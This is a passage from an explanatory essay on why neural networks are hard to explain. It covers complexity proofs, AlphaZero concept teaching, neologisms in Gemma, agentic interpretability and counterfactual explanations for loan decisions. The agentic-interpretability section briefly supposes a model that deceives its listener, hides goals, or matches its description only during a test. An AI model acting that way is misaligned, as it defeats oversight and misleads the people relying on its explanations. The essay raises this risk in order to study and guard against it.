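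Simulatability is a poor test of understanding in either form. The bank's staff could follow applicants down the tree for years without noticing that it refuses nearly everyone under 25, a fact that someone who had never followed a path could learn from one sentence. Nobody can check a calculation by hand if it would take 33,000 years, but a shorter account of what it achieves may still be possible. Appel and Haken had such an account of a program whose steps nobody could verify.

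### An unpredictable education

A network might also be hard to explain because of how it acquired its weights. Learning opacity is Stein and Raidl's term for not knowing how and why the weights changed during training. They attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to context.

A formula that biologists use for animal populations illustrates sensitivity to the starting point. It calculates each generation from the one before:

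next = 4 × current × (1 − current)

Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 give 0.9996 and 0.9984 after one step, and about 0.0016 and 0.0064 after two. After ten steps they give 0.53 and 0.996. The rule is simple and involves no chance, but anyone who measured the starting value slightly wrong would soon be unable to predict the population.

For neural networks, Stein and Raidl think the exact starting weights matter less than the strategy for choosing them. Researchers usually draw the weights at random from a range or bell curve, and changing the width of that range or curve can decide whether training succeeds. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to learn a classification task under one setting and learned it under another. In another experiment, the choice of setting changed the error rate on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. By comparison, the winning error rate in the best-known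 image recognition contest fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. These effects are big, but a new setting for the whole network is a much larger change than the one from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl concede that the comparison depends on what counts as a small change.

Feedback arises because each weight's adjustment depends on all the other weights. In the loan network, the weight of 1.5 does not change while the network trains on the applicant with equal income and debts, because her h1 is zero. Suppose another borrower's record then raises the first hidden unit's bias from 0 to 0.1. Now h1 is 0.1 for the original applicant, and her record starts to change the weight of 1.5. That changes the network's errors on other borrowers, which changes the next round of adjustments. A patient person could trace all this in a network with nine numbers, but researchers have struggled to find a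 useful theory of how the weights evolve in networks with millions, and they rely on experiments instead.

A network's predictions can depend on small details of its training data. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers altered one training image by an amount too small to see. This changed the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples matters too. When researchers trained a network first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on more varied shapes, its accuracy on new images depended on when they made the switch.

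On this account, specialists lack a qualitative understanding of training. Unlike weather forecasters, who can never measure the whole atmosphere, researchers can record every weight at every step and run the training again. Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of access or of cognitive limitation. The claim about access is convincing, but the claim about cognition is harder to accept, since foreseeing a result without calculating it depends on the abilities of the mind, and a quicker mind might do it.

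They also report that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers hope for, that key concepts lack clear definitions, and that some findings have failed to replicate. Better research practice could fix much of this, so this evidence gives little support to the idea that opacity is irreducible.

It is also unclear how far an opaque training history makes the finished network opaque. Nobody could have predicted the course of evolution, but anatomists can explain how a heart pumps blood. Sarkar, however, writes that explaining a model without its training data is like explaining the course of a river from the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. Both comparisons seem fair, for different questions. If a loan applicant asks what the network did with her debts, the explanation lies in the network itself, but if she asks why it treats debt so harshly,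 the explanation lies in the training data about other borrowers.

### What computer scientists have proved

Proofs about explanation come from computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For hard problems, every known general method can need a number of steps that multiplies with each addition to the input. If applicants answer 60 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10^18 possible sets of answers, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 36 years to check them all. One more question would double that time. Most computer scientists believe that hard problems have no fast general method, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

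Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to test the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. For models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, they asked how hard it is to answer several questions about a single decision. The results below use a refused loan as the example.

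| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest answers the applicant must change to get the loan? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Do these particular answers guarantee refusal, whatever the others are? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees refusal? | Hard | Tractable | Harder still |
| How many of the possible applicants who share these answers would get the loan? | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

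A linear model that scores loan applications adds a fixed number of points for each answer, so a clerk can list what each change would gain, start with the most valuable, and stop when the total passes the threshold. In a neural network, the value of one change can depend on another. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and b be 1 if she owns a home, with each 0 otherwise. A hidden unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both are true and 0 in every other case. If an applicant has neither, getting just one gains her nothing, but getting both may win her the loan, which a clerk who assessed each change separately would miss.

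Barceló and colleagues show that units of this sort can be combined to imitate any logical circuit, so a network can encode a puzzle. In the map puzzle they use, the aim is to choose as few junctions as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. Any such map can be turned into a network and an input for which finding the smallest change solves the puzzle. A fast method of explaining all networks in this way would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have been trying to do for decades.

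The table doesn't divide the models neatly into readable and unreadable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Counting is formally as hard for linear models as for networks, although a computer can quickly approximate the answer for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under some further assumptions, the smallest change is harder to find in networks of 36 layers than in networks of 6.

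These results concern explanations that link a decision to the applicant's answers. Other researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a small group of neurons that would produce some behaviour on its own. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1,000 possible groups, a number with 302 digits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this search are hard. Keeping the network shallow does not generally help. Many versions also remain hard when researchers accept a circuit that is nearly the smallest, or a method that only usually works.

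Less ambitious searches turned out to be tractable. One looks for a group of neurons that produces the behaviour and includes at least one neuron whose removal would stop it, even if others are superfluous. Someone can start with the whole network and remove neurons one by one until the behaviour fails, which must happen by the time none are left. The group that remained just before the failure meets the requirement, and finding it in a network of 1,000 neurons takes at most 1,000 trials. However, the group may be nearly as large as the network, in which case it explains very little.

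Both papers prove that no single procedure can quickly answer certain questions for every possible network, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, but they don't prove that any particular network is hard to explain.

### Hard cases and actual cases

The proof concerns the worst case, so it needs only one family of networks that are hard to explain. It builds those networks to encode the map puzzle, rather than training them on data about borrowers or on photographs. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also a hard problem in theory, yet delivery firms find good routes every day. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work and call for measures closer to practice.

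Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case, arguing that so little is known about trained networks that it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without assuming anything about them. They add that experience so far fits the theory. Existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another, and often return circuits that match the network on the inputs tested but not on others. This is fair evidence that the search is difficult, but it doesn't show that the difficulty is the one in the proofs, because the methods are new and may be failing because they are crude.

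The gap between the proofs and the claim about human minds is wider. Complexity theory measures the work of finding an answer, and an answer can be hard to find but easy to grasp. For example, finding the smallest change that reverses a network's decision may take a computer years, but a single run of the network shows whether a proposed change reverses it. A single run can't show that no smaller change would do, but an applicant may not care. The refused applicant needs no mathematics to understand that owing 22,000 instead of 30,000 would reverse the decision.

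Sufficient reasons are harder to check. A loan officer who says "we refused you because of your missed payments, and nothing else on the form could have changed that" is making a claim about every combination of the other answers. If there are 40 yes-or-no answers, there are about a trillion combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need almost 13 days. The explanation is easy to understand, but nobody at the counter can check it, and for a neural network there may be no fast way to do so. The difficulty is in knowing whether a short explanation is true, which is a separate objection from there being no short explanation.

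Barceló and colleagues call their measure a stand-in for interpretability and say that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. Their results support the folk belief that neural networks are harder to explain than decision trees, but don't show how long the explanation would be.

### Gases, weather and three planets

The most natural reply to these large numbers is that people understand many things without tracking every part. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, roughly 20 billion times the number of weights in Mistral Large 4. Yet a schoolchild can learn that halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Sarkar makes the same point about liquids, noting that engineers can often model their flow with equations that ignore the particles.

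A system with few parts is not necessarily simple either. Sarkar's example is the three-body problem. Newton's laws fully describe how three planets pull on one another, but no general formula gives their positions at a given time, so astronomers have to approximate them step by step. Together with the one-line law that 10^22 molecules can obey, this example suggests that the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to whether people can understand it.

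The reply is that physicists know laws that summarize how gases behave, while trained networks may have no such laws. One reason to expect this difference is that pressure is an average over molecules that are much alike, so their individual differences cancel out and swapping two of them changes nothing. Training, however, gives each weight in a network its own role. If the loan network's output weights of 1.5 and −1 were swapped, the score would rise with debts above 20,000. The refused applicant's estimated chance of repaying would go from 12% to 62%, and she would get her loan.

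In a related argument, Nguyen says that complexity alone can't be the obstacle, since brains and large collections of molecules are complex too. Mature sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the atom or the cell, and answer it there. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, in the interaction of layers, in training or in the data. The features that a network learns also rarely have descriptions as obvious as a molecule's formula or an electron's mass and spin. Researchers have found some features that do, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction, but these are isolated cases.

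Nguyen allows that networks obey some summary laws. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. If loss were proportional to size raised to the power −0.1, a network ten times as large would have 79% of the loss, and one a hundred times as large would have 63%. Laws of this form have held over many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to predict the results of expensive training before paying for it. But a scaling law can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant, just as the gas law can't predict where a particular molecule will go.

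Weather is a better model for her question. The atmosphere is very sensitive to small disturbances, and forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but a meteorologist can still explain why it rained on Tuesday by pointing to a cold front or an area of low pressure. Nobody would guess at these by looking at the motions of individual molecules. People had watched the sky for thousands of years before Norwegian meteorologists introduced the idea of a front, around the end of the First World War. Stein and Raidl, though pessimistic, end with a similar hope, suggesting that finding the right level of coarse detail might be a promising way to simplify machine learning systems. Their own example of feedback in nature, foxes and rabbits, shows what that could mean. Nobody can write a useful formula for the fate of each animal, but ecologists have equations for how the two populations rise and fall.

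A network may have no equivalent of fronts or populations. But this is very hard to establish, because failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest description of every string of numbers. Finding a faithful short account of a large network would refute the claim for that network, but twenty years of failed searching would only make the claim more believable, since an account might exist that researchers still lacked the idea needed to state.

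## The view that networks use unfamiliar concepts that people can learn

People who lack the concepts needed to describe a network might be able to learn them from the network itself. Been Kim and John Hewitt set out this view at Google DeepMind, where Kim also worked with Lisa Schut of the University of Oxford. All three think that trained networks divide up the world differently from people. In this debate, a machine concept is a regularity that a model has learned and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, the loan network's first hidden unit computes how far an applicant's income exceeds her debts, a concept that any banker could name. Kim, Hewitt and Schut are more interested in concepts that nobody can name yet, and they think people can learn some of them. They accept something like Burrell's mismatch between networks and human reasoning, but they expect that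 human reasoning can adapt.

### Two overlapping circles

Kim illustrated this view in 2022 with two overlapping circles. Circle H contains people's concepts and the knowledge and abilities that depend on them, and circle M contains the same for machines. The overlap is what both know, and the rest of each circle is what only people or only machines know.

Chess provides examples of concepts that people and machines share. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. The usual example of concepts that only machines have comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game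 surprised both Lee and the commentators.

One surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, because a program can also find good moves by calculating further ahead than people can. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge.

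The view doesn't require a sharp boundary between the concepts that people and networks share and those they don't. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts they seem to share would differ on close inspection. They mention a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to whatever they would call sentiment, but it may not.

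In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a separate group (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a chess network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. This is consistent with the idea that the network departs from human concepts as it works out a move. But accuracy can also be low because researchers described the concept in the wrong terms, as those who studied the Othello network did when they looked for black and white pieces.

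### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. For each position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero rates above the others. Schut and colleagues looked for what distinguished that line from the lower-rated ones.

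They assumed that a concept is a direction in the space of the network's activations, like the direction for money. Suppose a layer has three units, which output (3, 1, 2) for a position in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) for the matching position in a rejected line. A direction that accounts for the preference should have a higher dot product with the preferred line's outputs. Both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) meet this condition, since the first gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected line, and the second gives −2 and −4. A second rejected line, with outputs of (2, 1, 1), rules out (0, 0, −1), which gives −1 for that line and only −2 for the preferred one. The direction (1, 0, 0) still works because it gives the second rejected line 2, which is less than 3.

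Schut and colleagues made many such comparisons for each concept, including some with lines that diverged from the preferred one a few moves later. A computer then found the direction that satisfied them all while keeping the total size of its entries as small as possible, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They reversed the comparison for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Nobody ever had to say what a direction meant. The researchers acknowledge that the method misses any concept that AlphaZero doesn't store as a direction.

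To find difficult ideas, "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" used chess positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. It searched two of the network's late layers, where AlphaZero's games varied in more ways than human games did. In one of these layers, positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857 independent directions, compared with 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games.

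Many of the resulting directions fitted only one position or matched something people already knew, so the researchers filtered them, first by checking whether they could teach each concept to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

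The researchers next filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction by combining directions from human games, and then by combining directions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match no matter how many directions they combined. This removed a further 27.1%, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters. However, the novelty filter measures what people play rather than what they know, so an idea that grandmasters had long understood but avoided as unsound could pass as new.

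### Four world champions

Positions that exemplify a concept work well as chess puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes time and lets Black prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

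Schut and colleagues gave such puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, a total that seems to count the first set twice. The researchers marked an answer correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

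| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (44% or 47%) |

The last entry is uncertain because that player's published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, not 7 of 15. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

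All four players improved, but the study was small. Of the 13 concepts tested, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, with a reported standard error (the amount by which chance would typically shift such an average) of 0.12, which looks too low. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses of at least one puzzle imply a standard error of 0.3 or more. The gain would probably still be too large to explain by chance, but the evidence would be weaker. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle is enough to create a gain. They call the result a proof of concept and say that only a larger study could support statistical conclusions.

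A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The study describes no grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then took the same final test. Such players might also have improved, just by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues raise a similar worry, that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves, but reply that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious. That is plausible, but their experiment on AI students gives a reason for doubt. Students trained on one concept's positions improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. If one concept's puzzles taught the AI to play more like AlphaZero in general, they could have done the same for the grandmasters, raising their scores without teaching them the particular concept.

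The learners were also among the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues chose them for that reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. A queen manoeuvre whose benefit appears only after a dozen moves may be within a champion's zone but far beyond a club player's. The researchers suggest that other learners may need different teaching methods, so the study gives little direct reason to think that beginners could learn these concepts.

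The chess lessons bear on the argument from training because they did not require the players to know about weights, activations or search. The players needed to know chess well, and a machine learning engineer with a moderate chess rating would presumably have learned less from the same puzzles. If the same is true in other fields, an underwriter with thirty years' experience might learn more from an insurance model than the people who built it would.

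### Examples without words

Schut and colleagues deliberately never gave the grandmasters a name or written description for any concept, to avoid the errors that generated descriptions can contain. Whether the players had anything explained to them depends partly on what needed explaining, as one of the puzzles shows.

Early in a game, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, in line with the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour weakens the black king, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the standard count is nine points of material for six. White comes out better from this exchange because the black pawn is on h6, and would be losing if it were still on h7.

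This explains the move in ordinary words, and a moderate player can follow it. But nobody could describe what the puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues try, describing the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this may not capture the concept's depth, and it would fit many chess plans. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

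People learn a great deal this way. Chess coaches teach by setting puzzles on a theme, and people learn to recognise faces without definitions. But qualitative understanding includes being able to say both how and why a system behaves as it does. The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, and some of their comments on individual positions gave good reasons for the moves, but nobody tested whether they could state the general idea.

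That may not matter to a player, who only has to find the move, but it matters a lot to someone who has to explain a model. A doctor who had learned from examples to predict a diagnostic model's results could act on them with more confidence, but couldn't give a patient the reasons for them.

People who learn from a model's examples can also pick up its faults, though this risk is easy to miss in chess. The grandmasters learned why certain moves are good, and AlphaZero is so strong that this is nearly the same as learning why it plays them. A lending model's decisions may not be as sound. If the model were unfairly harsh on people who rent their homes, a loan officer who studied its decisions might become harsh on them too. If given a stated reason, such as "we refuse most tenants", the officer could object to it. So it seems right to say that the grandmasters were taught, and to reserve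 "explanation" for something that a learner can also question and pass on.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating new words for the concepts that networks use. Chess players can discuss one another's games briefly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed over many games and conversations. People would need similar terms to discuss the concepts behind AlphaZero's play or a language model's behavior. These words would need a useful level of detail. A word like "thing" applies everywhere but conveys almost nothing, while a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete mechanical account of a network to the overly specific kind of word.

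They also think a new label makes researchers less likely to see a familiar concept in a network just because they hope to find it. If researchers called OpenAI's neuron a detector of "sentiment-M", with M for machine, the name would remind them that they still had to find out how it differed from sentiment.

Some people expect the gap to close without any new words, because models that once struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write poems, code and emails, and larger models might come to share all of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues answer that the gap appeared to narrow only while machines were approaching human ability, and that machines which surpass people will widen it. They add that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer, and that nobody can follow the reasoning behind the change, if there is any. The first argument is weaker, because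 a machine can surpass people by being faster, without having any concepts they lack.

Others object that existing words are enough, since people can combine them to describe anything new. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that a new word is more convenient, since someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time and could not form "houseboat".

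The concession makes the proposal more modest than their paper's title, and it limits how much new words can help a non-specialist. A 300-word account of AlexNet could be accurate if some of the words were new and stood for complicated ideas, but it would be short only for readers who had already learned those words. Anyone else would have to be taught the vocabulary first, and the lessons would add back the length that the new words saved. Feynman's point about explanations applies here too, since an explanation can't rely on words the listener doesn't yet understand.

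Hewitt and colleagues tried a simple way of making such words. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma, a small language model from Google, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then wrote prompts containing the word, paired each with a wanted and an unwanted answer, and adjusted the word's embedding until the model was more likely to produce the wanted answers.

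Two of the researchers' three trials taught Gemma a human concept. One word made it follow requests for long answers, which it had otherwise ignored, and another made its answers more varied. The third trial was meant to capture one of Gemma's own concepts for people to learn. The researchers had Gemma grade its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that the word stood for "good" as Gemma judges it. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, the answer was effusive. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe, and refusals were among the answers it tended to grade lowest. The difference in grades was modest, an average of 3.8 against 3.2 on a scale where Gemma gave most answers a 4. Still, a person could learn something from this about which answers Gemma grades as bad.

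Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the language model Gemma what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Adding the word to a prompt moved Gemma's answers, on average, 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then gave Gemma a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed the replies into a description. To check each description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions moved Gemma's answers 83% of the way on average, although nobody had given Gemma definitions of the words.

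The test shows only that a network's description of a word works on a model, not that it explains the word to a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut Gemini's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief", and the researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms. Full descriptions can also fail to tell people what a word means. The description of the word for wrong answers called for replies that were either enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, often with a single random word. It produced wrong answers even more reliably than the training examples did, at 127% of the distance, but a person who read it would not learn that the word meant "incorrect".

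The researchers also chose most of the concepts in these experiments in advance, and most were human ones. The closest to a machine concept was the quality of being an answer that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People have no everyday term for this quality. When the prompt used a new word for it, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma had learned something from Gemini, but the researchers didn't test whether people could learn it too.

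### A model that teaches

People would still have to learn a list of new words, and a language model might help them do so. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model hold a conversation with the person who wants to understand it. The model would work out what that person knows and where they are confused, and use this to decide what to explain next. It would volunteer clarifications as well as answer questions, and the person would come to understand the model better. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a network's internals without its cooperation.

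Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero that can talk teaches a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. The model labels a new concept, designs puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answers the player's questions. This would apply Vygotsky's zone to each learner separately, whereas the grandmasters all received the same kind of lesson. It would also address the failure Yudkowsky describes, in which an expert begins an explanation too many steps ahead of the listener.

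Kim and colleagues consider the need greatest for lay people. Developers get a sense of their models by training and prompting them all day, but most users don't have that chance. Human understanding may fall further behind as models improve. Kim and colleagues also cite research on earlier technologies to argue that opacity often deepens social divisions or excludes people. These are good reasons to want the method to work for lay people, but the paper doesn't test whether it would. Other researchers have tested machine-written explanations on ordinary participants.

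The proposal acknowledges that it depends on the model's cooperation. A conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its listener, so the proposal recommends inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as checking for deception or hidden goals. It judged in June 2025 that the most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which gave people a chance to catch up. It also suggests questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. That might help specialists with access to the network, but people such as a bank's customers, who supposedly need these conversations most, couldn't check the model's answers this way.

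An honest model could also mislead people. Kim and colleagues concede that models don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who speak fluently but can't state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person's questions would help the person and the model work out the answer together. The model's explanation could still be wrong, however fluent and patient it is, and the better the model adapts to its listener, the harder the error could be to notice.

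Such conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the listener's replies shape what comes next and people differ widely in what they know and how they like to learn. The paper suggests using language models as stand-ins for human listeners during development, which would be quick and cheap. The result with "lack" is a reason for caution, since a word that conveys something to one model may mean nothing to a person.

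Their best test has the listener predict, after the conversation, how the model will judge new cases, such as which answers it will call good. The researchers then compare the predictions with what the model does. Most bad explanations would fail, because the listeners would predict wrongly. But a model that matched its own description only during the test would pass.

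## The view that people can do without an explanation of the network

Some writers think that most non-specialists can manage without understanding the network, much as airline passengers manage without understanding jet engines. They disagree about what people need instead. Some would give each person a short answer to the question they asked. Cynthia Rudin would replace the network with a model simple enough to read, wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Others would rely on tests of the network and on the experts who run them.

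### An answer fitted to the question

When people explain things to each other, they leave almost everything out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reports that people expect to hear only one or two of an event's causes, which may be infinite in number. For example, most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without describing everything that led up to it.

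Everyday explanations are also contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil, and they often leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either.

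The refused loan applicant, who earns 30,000 and owes 30,000, might ask why the bank lent to her sister but not to her. If the sister owes the same but earns 50,000, the answer is the applicant's income. The applicant might instead ask why the bank lent to her a year ago but not now. If she earned the same then but owed only 20,000, the answer is her debts. Both answers are true of the loan network and can be given without mentioning its hidden units.

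Contrastive explanations can avoid the problem of length. An explanation of an image network doesn't have to compress millions of weights if the listener only wants to know why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle. "Because it has eight legs" is enough, without mentioning eyes or wings, provided the network did respond to the legs. But not every question involves a contrast. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious. A refusal by the bank's model is often a surprise, but a journalist who wants to know how the model works is asking a plain question and needs a fuller answer.

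Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a standard form for short answers about automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a decision and other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else unchanged. In their example, a bank tells a refused borrower that she earns £30,000 and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the change should be as small as possible, though they think several different counterfactuals are often more useful than the one with the smallest change.

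Such a statement gives the borrower some of the reason for the bank's refusal and shows her what to change before she applies again. It can also help her dispute the decision. A company may hold tens of thousands of records about one person, and this borrower now knows to check the one that lists her income. The bank doesn't have to describe its network or reveal its trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could meaningfully describe a network with over ten million weights, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

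They justify calling this an explanation by comparing it to explanations of people's beliefs. You might trust a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he weren't a Capricorn, you wouldn't trust him" correctly explains your trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, a counterfactual can be true of the bank's model even if the model is wrong about who repays loans. So the borrower learns that her income affected the bank's decision, but not whether the bank had a good reason to consider it.

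Counterfactuals are less dependable as advice. To earn £45,000 the borrower might have to change careers, and the model might rate people in new jobs lower. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest counterfactuals that change several facts at once, such as income and career.

Other people involved in the same loan would ask different questions. Zednik distinguishes between asking what a system does and asking why it does it. A bank teller only needs to know what it does, including details such as the right format for a date of birth. The manager, the applicant and the regulator need to know why, and Zednik argues that they should look for the answer outside the network, in the facts about borrowers that its numbers represent. A regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to associate foreign birth with risk, and can leave engineers to study how the network stores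 a birthplace.

Zednik's example is an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A commander who heard this would know not to fire on the basis of the network's output, without learning anything about its layers. The explanation is short because people already have a word for clouds. Zednik warns that networks can also track features that people can't easily recognise or label. For those features, the commander would need one of the new concepts that Kim and her colleagues hope to teach.

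### Who chooses the reason

Somebody has to choose which one or two causes to mention, and that person may not be on the listener's side. Suppose a lender's model rejected an applicant but would have approved her if she had either earned more or lived in a different district. The lender can truthfully tell her about the income and leave out the district, so she never learns what may be her best ground for complaint.

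Miller gives some reason to worry about this. He notes that an explainer and a listener can have different goals, and that the explainer may care more about persuading the listener than about conveying the true cause. He even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. A bank might consider it positive for refused applicants to accept its decision without contesting it.

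The proposal by Wachter and colleagues mostly answers this objection. They would have lenders give several different counterfactuals, which applicants or outside auditors could request through an automated service. If that service accepted any question, the applicant could choose the foil herself, for example by asking what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere. A lender could also promise by contract to lend to her if she met the stated terms within a certain time, so that a false answer would cost the lender money.

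This reply works well for lies about single decisions, since running the model once can expose them. Omissions are harder to catch, because the applicant has to think of the right question. Wachter and colleagues also assume some limit on how many counterfactuals a lender must provide, since unlimited answers could reveal its trade secrets or help people game the model. They accept that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. An auditor would have to compare how the model treats many people, so an applicant who suspects discrimination still depends on someone else.

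### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations applies even when everyone is honest. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that matched a black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives the explanation can't tell whether her case is in that 10%. On this argument, the bank with the nine-number network should replace it with the lending rule that matches it.

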